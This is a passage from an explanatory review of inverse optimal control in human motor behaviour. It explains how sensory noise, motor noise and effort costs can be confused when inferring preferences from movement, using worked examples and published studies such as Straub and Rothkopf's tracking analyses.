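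The assumption of linear dynamics is also restrictive, because the dynamics of a real arm are nonlinear. Straub and colleagues later extended the likelihood approach to nonlinear systems, such as a two-joint arm, and used it to estimate the actor's sensory noise as well as the cost.

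## How the actor's own sensory error is read as a preference

People who are unsure where their hand is have good reason to correct only part of any error they sense, because some of that error probably comes from their senses. An observer who assumes that they perceive perfectly will mistake these weak corrections for a dislike of effort. Conversely, if the observer's model leaves out effort, someone who prefers not to move much can seem to have poor eyesight. The worked examples are again invented.

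### Weak corrections from uncertain senses

Suppose the actor keeps a hand on a target indefinitely and weights effort and error equally, so that the true gain L is 0.618. The observer's recording is now perfect, but the actor's senses are noisy. The actor senses the hand's position just before each command, forms an estimate x̂ of it, and issues −Lx̂.

Suppose the actor combines predictions and sensations in the best possible way, which for this model is a procedure called the Kalman filter. The remaining error, x − x̂, is then uncorrelated with the estimate. (Otherwise the actor could use the correlation to improve the estimate.) The variance of the true position is therefore the variance of the estimate plus the variance of the error, so the estimate varies less than the hand does. An observer who fits the commands to the true positions finds the gain

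L × cov(x̂, x)/var(x) = L × var(x̂)/var(x)

If the ratio of the two variances is 0.8, the apparent gain is 0.494 and the inferred r/q is 2.07 instead of 1. An observer with accurate commands and a noisy camera would get the same figures, but here a better camera would not help. It also makes no difference here whether the observer records the commands or calculates them from the positions, whereas with camera error the direction of the bias depended on which method the observer used.

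The size of the bias depends on how noisy the senses are compared with the muscles:

| Sensory noise, relative to execution noise (standard deviations) | var(x̂)/var(x) | Apparent gain | Inferred r/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 3.64 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 10.5 |

The actor has the same preferences and the same true gain in every row. The gain stays the same because sensory noise affects only the filter gain when all the noise has a constant size. Control engineers call this the separation principle. According to *The modularity of action and perception revisited* (2018), the principle also requires the actor to have an accurate copy of its own commands.

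As with motor noise, the randomness itself causes little bias. The bias arises because the actor sensibly allows for the error, in this case by filtering. An actor who took every sensation at face value would respond to the true position plus a random error. That error is unrelated to the position, so it would average out and the observer would find the correct gain.

Recordings can help distinguish a reluctant actor, who corrects weakly at every step, from an uncertain one, who is slow to start. The actor in the example, whose variance ratio is 0.8, and an actor with perfect senses and a true gain of 0.494 both have 51% of a deviation left after one step, on average. After two steps, the actor with perfect senses has 26% left, but the actor with noisy senses has only 22% left, having had another chance to notice the deviation. An observer who models the whole sequence can use this difference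 to estimate the sensory noise and the effort weight together.

### Estimating sensory noise and costs together

Straub and colleagues do this for nonlinear systems. They also use belief tracking, but they first have to replace the dynamics with a linear approximation that changes from step to step. They can do this because a nonlinear system behaves almost like a linear one near any given movement.

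Solving the forward problem this way normally takes many rounds, because the best movement and the approximation depend on each other. In the inverse problem, the observer already has a recorded movement and can build the approximation around it. One backward pass then gives the feedback gains, and one forward pass gives the filter gains. The approximation also requires the commands, which the observer can't see, so Straub and colleagues use the ones that would come closest to producing the recorded movement without noise. They use these values only for the approximation and still treat the commands as unknown when they calculate the likelihood.

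They tested the method on a simulated two-joint arm, a person walking to a target, and two standard control problems, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. In each task they estimated the weights on effort and final velocity and the sizes of the motor and sensory noise. They drew 100 random sets of these parameters per task and simulated 50 movements for each set. Each estimate for the arm took a little over two minutes on average.

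For comparison, they used a maximum causal entropy model. This baseline assumes that the actor knows the true state, and it takes the filled-in commands as the actor's real choices. Such models usually estimate only costs, but Straub and colleagues extended this one to estimate noise as well. The table shows the median relative errors when the actor's senses were noisy:

| Task | Straub and colleagues' method | Causal entropy baseline |
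|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.11 | 0.93 |
| Navigation | 0.31 | 1.99 |
| Pendulum | 0.12 | 2.21 |
| Cart and pole | 0.41 | 3.82 |

A median error of 0.11 means that half of the estimates were within 11% of the true value. The baseline's errors are much larger, but each median combines errors in the costs and the noise levels, so it doesn't show how inaccurate the inferred preferences were. In the reaching task, the baseline's noise estimates were especially poor. The comparison also favours the new method, since the simulated actors behaved as its model assumes.

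With real people, the observer would still need the right form of the dynamics and the noise. Straub and colleagues also expect the method to be inaccurate when an actor's beliefs are far from a normal distribution, for instance when the actor thinks a target is in one of two places far apart. They doubt it would work with many unknown parameters.

### A detour to the light

The examples so far assume that the actor's senses work equally well everywhere. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) explains that in a linear model with constant sensory noise, a command moves the hand but does not change how uncertain the actor will be, so the actor has no reason to move just to gain information. If the noise depends on position, the actor may have a reason to take a detour for information, and an observer can mistake that detour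 for a preference.

Researchers often study this with the light-dark task, in which an agent must reach a target in a room that is bright only in one part. In Straub and colleagues' version, the light is at horizontal position 5, and the standard deviation of the sensory noise is σ times the agent's horizontal distance from the light.

A simplified version shows how the detour arises. Let the target be at the horizontal position 0 and the agent at 2. The agent knows its horizontal position but is unsure of its vertical one, with a standard deviation of 1. It makes one move, takes one look, and then makes a final move towards the target. With σ = 0.2 and an effort weight of 0.01, the expected cost depends on where the agent looks:

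| Horizontal position of the look | Variance of the vertical estimate afterwards | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (halfway to the target) | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 2 (the starting point) | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 3.5 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| 5 (at the light) | 0 | 0.35 |

The agent's best plan is to move from 2 to 3.5, away from the target, because sensing its position more accurately is worth the extra effort, though not enough to justify going all the way to the light. An observer who assumes the agent has perfect senses expects it to divide the journey into two equal moves and stop at 1. To explain the stop at 3.5, this observer has to add a cost on the squared distance from the light, with a weight of about 0.033, which is more than three times the effort weight. The observer therefore infers that the agent prefers to be near the light, when it moves closer only to sense its position better.

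The scatter in final positions would help distinguish the two explanations. An agent with perfect senses that preferred the light would finish almost exactly at the target's height. The uncertain agent typically misses by about 0.3, even after its detour.

Straub and colleagues simulated 100 journeys by an agent with a σ of 0.2 and no preference for the light. The agent moved towards the light first and then to the target. Their method estimated σ roughly correctly and inferred almost no preference for the light. The baseline located the target correctly but got σ wrong, and it attributed the detour to a preference for the right-hand part of the room.

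It is unclear how common this mistake is. When Straub and colleagues compared the methods over 100 random sets of parameters, the two gave comparable estimates of the preference for the light, and the baseline located the target more precisely. The baseline failed completely only at estimating the sensory noise. But every simulated agent in this comparison had at least a slight preference for the light, so the comparison did not test whether the observer would infer a preference that didn't exist. The preference may also be hard to estimate with either method, because in other simulations, adding a preference for the light hardly changed the path of an agent that was already going there for information.

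### How effort can look like poor eyesight

Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, examine the reverse error. In conventional perception experiments, people answer hundreds of questions, each with two possible answers. Continuous psychophysics is faster. People follow a moving target with a cursor, a finger or their eyes, and researchers infer how well they see it from how well they follow it.

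Earlier researchers used the Kalman filter alone to analyse recordings of people following a target with a cursor. They assumed that the cursor is always at the person's best guess of the target's position, so they took slow following as a sign that the person could not see the target well. But a person who sees the target perfectly may also follow it slowly because they do not want to make large movements.

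Suppose someone with perfect eyesight follows a target that takes a random step at every moment. If tracking error and effort have equal weights, the cursor covers 62% of the remaining distance each time. A person who makes no allowance for effort would move their best guess by 62% towards each new sensation if their sensory noise were as large as the target's steps. An observer who leaves out effort and matches this behaviour therefore finds, after allowing for any constant delay,

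variance of the sensory noise / variance of the target's steps = (1 − L)/L²

The right-hand side is the formula for r/q, so the observer has calculated the person's ratio of effort to error but reports it as sensory noise. A likelihood fit would estimate less sensory noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.45 steps, because sensory noise should make the cursor jitter and that scatter is missing. The estimate would still not be zero. If the person's hand is unsteady, the observer has to attribute that to sensory noise too.

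Straub and Rothkopf compared four models, each of which adds something to the one before:

| Model | What can explain the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer (Kalman filter) | Sensory noise about the target |
| Optimal actor | Also motor variability and uncertainty about the cursor's position |
| Bounded actor | Also a cost on actions |
| Subjective actor | Also mistaken beliefs about how the target moves |

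They first fitted all four models to simulated tracking by bounded and subjective actors. The two models without a cost on actions overestimated the sensory noise. The ideal observer, which also lacks motor variability, overestimated it most. The estimates from the other two models scattered around the true value.

For each model, Straub and Rothkopf calculated a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of parameters given the recordings and broad prior assumptions. With two minutes of simulated tracking, 95% of the probability for the sensory noise lay, on average, between 0.8 and 1.3 times the true value. They cite simulations of a conventional experiment in which about 20 minutes of trials gave a range of 0.6 to 1.6.

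A posterior distribution also shows which parameters are hard to separate. In one simulation, motor variability and the cost on actions were positively correlated, so the data would have fit a slightly noisier person who disliked effort slightly more almost as well. Straub and Rothkopf told the paper's reviewers that this applies only within a narrow range. Most of the probability for motor variability lay between 0.48 and 0.52, close to the true value of 0.5.

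A reviewer also asked how the method could separate sensory noise from a mistaken belief about the target, since both change how far a person moves their guess towards each new sensation. The reply was that only sensory noise makes the sensations themselves more variable. A person who wrongly believes that the target hardly moves will follow it slowly but steadily.

### Three people following a blurred target

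The main data came from an experiment by Bonnen and colleagues, in which three people used a computer mouse to follow a blurred blob on a noisy background. The blob moved randomly 60 times a second. It came in six widths, and wider blobs had less contrast and were harder to see. Each person completed 20 trials of 20 seconds at each width.

Straub and Rothkopf estimated a separate level of sensory noise for each width but kept the action cost and motor variability the same across widths. The three people differed in how variable their actions were and how much they minded effort. Two of them also seemed to believe, wrongly, that the target had a velocity that carried it onwards.

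The subjective actor predicted the data best for all three people. In a comparison of how well each model was estimated to predict new data, it received more than 98% of the weight and the ideal observer received almost none. The correlation between the target's and the cursor's velocities at different delays shows how quickly people respond. The pattern simulated by the subjective actor correlated with the real one at 0.86, compared with 0.61 for the ideal observer. Straub and Rothkopf report that adding a cost on actions improved the predictions most, while including mistaken beliefs made a smaller difference.

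These weights probably overstate the certainty. The models treat the noise as independent from frame to frame, at 60 frames per second. Each person contributed 144,000 frames, so even a slight advantage for one model adds up to overwhelming evidence. The reviewers raised this problem. Straub and Rothkopf accept that the assumption is a simplification but see no reason for it to favour one model over another.

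Other recordings mostly gave the same result. When three people followed a target with a finger, the subjective actor was the best model for two of them and the bounded actor for the third. The subjective actor also gave the most consistent estimates of a person's sensory noise when the researchers left out one target speed at a time. It was also the best model for the eye movements of one person, two macaques and a marmoset. In *Bayesian inference of perceptual uncertainty, behavioral costs, and prior beliefs*, Niehues, Straub and Rothkopf use neural networks to extend this kind of joint inference to tasks too complex for exact calculation.

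### A correction to the comparison with conventional thresholds

Better predictions don't prove that the inferred sensory noise is right, so Straub and Rothkopf checked it against an independent, conventional experiment that Bonnen and colleagues had run with the same people and blobs. The participants compared the positions of two blobs that appeared one after the other. Errors in seeing either blob can affect this judgement, so the researchers have to divide its uncertainty by √2 to get the uncertainty for a single blob, which they can then compare with the noise inferred from tracking.

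Their code multiplied by √2 instead, which made the conventional values twice as large as they should have been. Straub and Rothkopf (2024), in *Correction*, give the new ratios between the sensory noise inferred from tracking and the conventional value:

| Contrast | Model | Original ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five higher contrasts | Subjective actor | 1.20 | 2.39 |
| Five higher contrasts | Ideal observer | 1.73 | 3.46 |
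| Lowest contrast | Subjective actor | 2.20 | 4.40 |
| Lowest contrast | Ideal observer | 2.93 | 5.87 |

According to the correction, the paper's qualitative conclusions are unchanged. Including costs and motor variability still brings the estimates closer to the conventional ones, and both models' estimates still rise and fall with the conventional values (all correlations are above 0.88). But the agreement is much weaker than it first appeared. At the five higher contrasts, the subjective actor originally appeared to remove nearly three quarters of the ideal observer's excess over the conventional value. With the corrected figures, it removes less than half, and people still seem to see more than twice as poorly when tracking.

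The conversion also assumes that people in the conventional experiment combine all 15 frames of each blob perfectly. If they don't, their noise in a single frame is lower than calculated, and the discrepancy is even larger.

Some of the discrepancy may reflect real differences between the tasks. Conventional methods do not always agree with each other either. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that, at the lowest contrast, people may give up following a target they can still see, which would violate the assumption that the cost on actions is the same at every contrast. People may also combine what they see over a longer time at low contrast.

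A 2026 conference abstract, *Inferring Beliefs and Control Parameters from Continuous Behavior*, offers another possible explanation. It reanalyzes the same tracking experiment, estimating people's feedback gains directly, without choosing a cost function or assuming that people act optimally. The gains fell as the target became harder to see, although under the separation principle they should have stayed the same. The abstract attributes the fall to a simultaneous rise in sensory noise and in internal noise, which is noise in the person's own estimate. Even a small amount of internal noise breaks the separation principle, which fits Damiani and colleagues' finding that internal noise makes weaker corrections optimal.

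The abstract gives no figure for how much the gains fell. If the result holds, an observer who relied on the separation principle and estimated a separate cost for each contrast would conclude that people mind effort more when the target is faint. Straub and Rothkopf ruled this out by keeping the cost the same at every contrast. But the slower tracking then has to be attributed to sensory noise, the only parameter in their model that can change with contrast. This could partly explain why their estimates differ most from the conventional ones at the lowest contrast.

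## When noise and cost cannot be told apart, and when that matters

A recording of movement reflects both a person's noise and their cost, and many combinations of the two can fit it equally well. Measurements from outside the recording can rule out some of these combinations. Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. An observer can often predict a person's next reach without separating noise from cost, but may not be able to tell a robot what the person wanted without separating them.

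### Different people, same recordings

Take the actor who starts 10 cm from the target and issues one command, with an error weight q of 1. The apparent effort weight is r + k², so all four people below make the same average reach:

| True effort weight r | Motor noise k | Average shortfall (cm) | Scatter (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
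| 0 | 0.32 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

In a linear model, this trade-off requires signal-dependent noise, because constant noise does not change the average movement. Karg and colleagues add that when the dynamics are nonlinear, as in a real arm, even constant noise can change it.

An observer can use the scatter to identify the right row only if they know how the noise depends on the command. Suppose the scatter is 2.7 cm. If it grows in proportion to the command, k is 0.3 and the true effort weight is 0.01. If it is constant, the person has no reason to be cautious and the effort weight is 0.10. Both explanations fit the 10 cm reaches perfectly. Reaches of 20 cm would distinguish them, because proportional scatter would double and constant scatter would stay the same.

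An observer who assumes the wrong kind of noise can also miss a real preference. For example, a person might have a true effort weight of 0.10 and constant scatter. If the observer attributes the scatter to signal-dependent noise and subtracts 0.09, the estimate falls to 0.01, and the observer mistakes the person's dislike of effort for caution.

Even the right kind of noise is not enough, because caution depends on the noise that the person expects. Call this kₑ. The gain L then satisfies

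(1 − L)/L = r/q + kₑ²

Suppose two people have equally noisy muscles, with k = 0.3. One has an effort weight of 0.01 and expects that much noise. The other has an effort weight of 0.10 and expects none. Their reaches have the same average and the same scatter at every distance, so no number of such recordings can tell them apart.

Larger models allow more of this ambiguity. In the simulation with signal-dependent noise, Karg and colleagues matched the means and variances closely, but some of their cost weights were far from the true values. Given suitable starting points, their later algorithm provably finds a best fit. But in that proof, any parameters that reproduce the means and covariances count as a best fit, so it does not guarantee the right weights.

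### Goals and failures to pursue them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is much more general. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and accounts for all the person's mistakes. The observer has complete knowledge of the behaviour but sees nothing else.

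Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour. A person who stops 0.9 cm short of a target might therefore want to stop exactly there and plan perfectly, want nothing and stop there out of habit, or want the opposite of what they seem to want and always choose the worst way of getting it.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the absurd explanations are among the simplest, because a short program can construct them from the behaviour itself. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the length. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that a sensible explanation is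 longer because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Their results also assume a "reasonable" programming language.

Watching the person in more situations does not necessarily help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which observation alone cannot supply. They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes and so must already share some of these assumptions.

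An experimenter can help separate motor noise from cost by measuring the noise outside the task. Muscle noise is a property of the body, so in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework it belongs to the environment, which they assume the observer knows. The force-sharing experiments measured each finger's noise separately, which removed one unknown.

The reply is only partial, though. An experimenter who measures noise from a steady force assumes that the person is trying to hold the force steady, which is a small assumption about goals. The measurement also doesn't show how much noise the person expects or whether they plan well for it, so the observer still has to assume that people plan sensibly for roughly the noise they have. That assumption seems a reasonable starting point, and experiments can test parts of it.

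### Which parameters trade off

Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, studied these trade-offs for single actions, such as throwing a bean bag at a target. In their model, the actor sees the target imperfectly, combines this observation with a prior expectation about where targets usually are, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. They trained a neural network to compute that action for a wide range of parameters, which took about 10 minutes. Calculating which parameters are plausible for 60 recorded throws then takes about 10 seconds.

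With a weight β on squared error and 1 − β on squared effort, the best action is

a = β μ₀ʷ m¹⁻ʷ exp(σ²ₚ/2 − 3σᵣ²/2)

Here m is the distance the person senses, μ₀ is the centre of the prior expectation, and w is the weight the person gives to it. The motor noise is σᵣ, and the uncertainty that remains after looking is σₚ. Both are on a logarithmic scale, so 0.15 means roughly 15%.

The effort parameter and the motor noise affect the action only through the product β exp(−3σᵣ²/2). For example, someone with β = 0.9 and 15% motor noise chooses the same action as someone who doesn't mind effort at all (β = 1) and has 30% motor noise, although their scatter differs.

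On logarithmic axes, the responses lie around a straight line, so the data determine only three numbers: the line's height, its slope and the scatter around it. These cannot determine the model's five unknowns (β, μ₀, the motor noise, the sensory noise and the width of the prior), however many throws the observer records.

Straub and colleagues ran into these limits in their simulations. Their estimates of sensory noise and prior width were strongly correlated, because behaviour depends mainly on the ratio of the two. They therefore fixed the sensory noise at its true value, which an experimenter could measure in a separate perception test. Even then, throws that fell short could mean either that the person disliked effort or that they expected targets to be close. The same ambiguity arose when the cost penalised overshooting more than undershooting.

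Testing people at two levels of sensory noise can separate the effect of a person's prior from the effect of effort. In one simulation, the prior had a weight of 20% when the target was clear and 50% when it was harder to see, while the effect of effort stayed the same. With 45 trials at each level, the observer could estimate both the prior and the effort parameter well. With 90 trials at a single level, the estimates were less precise and more strongly correlated. This works only if people's costs stay the same when the target is harder to see, which may not have been true of the people following a blurred target.

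Data from real people can be just as ambiguous. One person reproduced forces of 10 to 160 newtons quite accurately, but the inferred prior depended greatly on which cost function the researchers assumed. For another person, who slid a virtual puck towards a target, the researchers could not tell from the data which cost function was best.

### Experiments that could break the tie

Each of the following designs resolves a different ambiguity:

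| Design | What it can separate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring motor noise in another task | Caution from a dislike of effort, if people know their own noise | How much noise the person expects |
| Repeating movements over several distances | Constant noise from signal-dependent noise | Effort from expected noise |
| Changing the reward for accuracy | Effort from caution | Whether people value accuracy as much as the experimenter intends |
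| Pushing the hand unexpectedly | Effort from uncertain senses or camera error | Effort from caution |
| Calibrating the cameras | Measurement noise from noise in the body | The sources of noise within the body |

Changing the reward for accuracy works because a higher q reduces the effort term in r/q + kₑ² but not the noise term. If the experimenter makes accuracy ten times as valuable, the average shortfall drops from 0.9 to 0.1 cm for the person with an effort weight of 0.10 who expects no noise. For the cautious person, it drops only from 0.9 to 0.8 cm, because a larger command would still add scatter. The test assumes that the muscles stay equally noisy and that the penalty for missing remains quadratic.

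Combining this design with a separate measurement of motor noise seems especially useful. Changing the reward reveals how much noise the person expects, and the separate task measures how much they have. If the two differ, the observer can attribute the excess caution to the person's mistaken belief about their own noise, which neither measurement could show alone.

Unexpected pushes help distinguish sensory uncertainty from reluctance to correct. After a push, an actor with uncertain senses corrects slowly at first and then faster, while a reluctant one removes the same share of the deviation at each step. The experimenter also knows the timing and force of each push, so independent camera errors average out over many pushes instead of biasing the estimated gain. But caution and effort both weaken the correction, so pushes alone do not separate them in the single-command model.

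An experimenter could also test caution directly by adding noise to a cursor in proportion to the person's command. If the added noise has a coefficient of 0.3, the cautious person should stop 1.6 cm short instead of 0.9 cm, after enough practice to learn how unreliable the cursor has become. Someone who ignores noise would keep stopping in the same place.

Camera calibration is necessary. Wang and colleagues point out that measurement noise changes the statistical distribution of the recorded states and commands, and more data from the same camera does not remove the resulting bias.

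### When mixing noise into the cost is harmless

An observer who only wants to predict the same person under the same conditions may not need any of these experiments. Suppose the true effort weight is 0.01 and k is 0.3, but the observer uses a noise-free model with an effort weight of 0.10. The table compares the best average behaviour in four situations with what this model predicts:

| Situation | Best average shortfall (cm) | Shortfall in the observer's model (cm) |
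|---|---|---|
| Same person, 10 cm reach | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Same person, 20 cm reach | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Same person with half the motor noise, 10 cm reach | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Robot without noise, 10 cm reach | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The wrong cost still predicts the average movement correctly at a new distance, because the noise grows with the command in the same way. The prediction fails when the noise for a given command changes, for instance if practice or an arm support makes the person steadier.

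The reaches to a bar were predicted successfully without a noise model. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents its method partly as a way for robots to recognise early what a person is about to do. The shared cost, fitted to 75 of about 1,500 reaches, had an average error of 12.5 degrees over the five starting postures. Costs fitted to each person separately across all postures had the same average error. For this kind of prediction, it probably makes little difference whether the large acceleration weight reflects caution or a preference. But the test covered the same people, task and arm dynamics, so it does not show that the cost would work for a robot.

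For a robot with precise motors, the mistake can substantially raise the true cost. With the true effort weight of 0.01, the robot should leave 1.0% of the distance uncorrected, but with the inferred weight of 0.10, it leaves 9.1%. On a 10 cm reach, this lowers the effort part of the true cost from 0.98 to 0.83 but raises the error part from 0.01 to 0.83, making the total about 67% higher than necessary.

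The loss can be smaller. With a true effort weight of 1 and an inferred weight of 1.09, the robot's true cost would be 0.2% higher than necessary. The mistake matters most when people care much more about accuracy than effort, because caution then makes up most of the apparent effort weight.

### Does a fitted cost work in a new setting?

Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, tested whether a cost inferred in one setting predicts behaviour in another. Eight people steered a virtual mass towards a target by pushing or pulling a fixed handle. The mass moved across a screen for about 1.7 seconds, and people earned up to 100 points depending on its final height. The penalty for missing grew with the square of the error and was the same in every setting.

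In the first setting, the mass responded linearly to force. In the second, the middle of the screen was the edge of a virtual cliff, and an additional force of 65 newtons pulled the mass down whenever it was below that edge. Two more settings combined the cliff with small or large random disturbances. The researchers fitted a quadratic cost to each person's behaviour in the linear setting, then used it to predict that person's behaviour near the cliff. They measured effort by the force on the handle and how quickly that force changed.

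They compared four measures: the greatest and average height of the mass, and the strongest force in each direction. With eight people, this gave 32 comparisons per setting:

| Setting | Average height, people (cm) | Average height, model (cm) | Correlation of positions | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (used for fitting) | 1.80 | 1.65 | 0.97 | 19 of 32 |
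| Cliff | 2.06 | 2.19 | 0.94 | 25 of 32 |
| Cliff, small disturbances | 3.73 | 5.33 | 0.88 | 29 of 32 |
| Cliff, large disturbances | 4.99 | 6.69 | 0.95 | 27 of 32 |

The costs correctly predicted the direction of the changes. People stayed further from the cliff when disturbances made it more dangerous, which shows that they take noise into account when they plan. But the model overestimated how far away they would stay. The high correlations are only weak evidence for the model, since any two paths from roughly the same starting height to the same target tend to be correlated.

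Berniker and colleagues concluded that they could neither show nor rule out that people keep the same sense of effort across settings. This seems right, because most of the comparisons had already failed in the setting used for fitting, so the model may have been a poor description of the task. But the researchers compared many trials per person with 5,000 simulated ones, so even fairly small differences could be statistically significant.

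Their model gave each person motor noise of constant size, so it could not represent caution about large forces. This could matter because the average peak force towards the target rose from about 7 newtons in the linear setting to 59 with the cliff and large disturbances. But in the settings with disturbances, people pushed harder than the model predicted, and more caution about large forces would not obviously explain that. Berniker and colleagues suggest other possible reasons, including too little practice, a cost that is not quadratic, and costs that change between tasks.

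They also note that any behaviour is optimal for at least one cost, one that penalises deviations from it. Predicting behaviour in a new setting is therefore a much stronger test of an inferred cost than fitting the original recordings.

### A robot meant to move like a person

Sometimes the aim is to reproduce human movement rather than to achieve the person's goal as well as possible. Bečanović and colleagues credit Mombaur and colleagues with popularising inverse optimal control as a way to learn human-like walking and transfer it to robots. The apparent effort weight may be the right one for this purpose. A precise robot with an effort weight of 0.10 stops 0.9 cm short, as the person does on average, while a robot with the person's true weight would look unusually exact.

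Even this robot would copy only the average movement, and only while conditions stay similar. If accuracy became ten times as valuable, it would stop 0.1 cm short, while a cautious person would still stop 0.8 cm short. To adapt as a person does, a robot therefore needs separate estimates of the person's cost and noise, and has to plan as though its own motors were just as noisy. The shared-task controller in *Study on Human-Variability-Respecting Optimal Control Affecting Human Interaction Experience* already uses such estimates.
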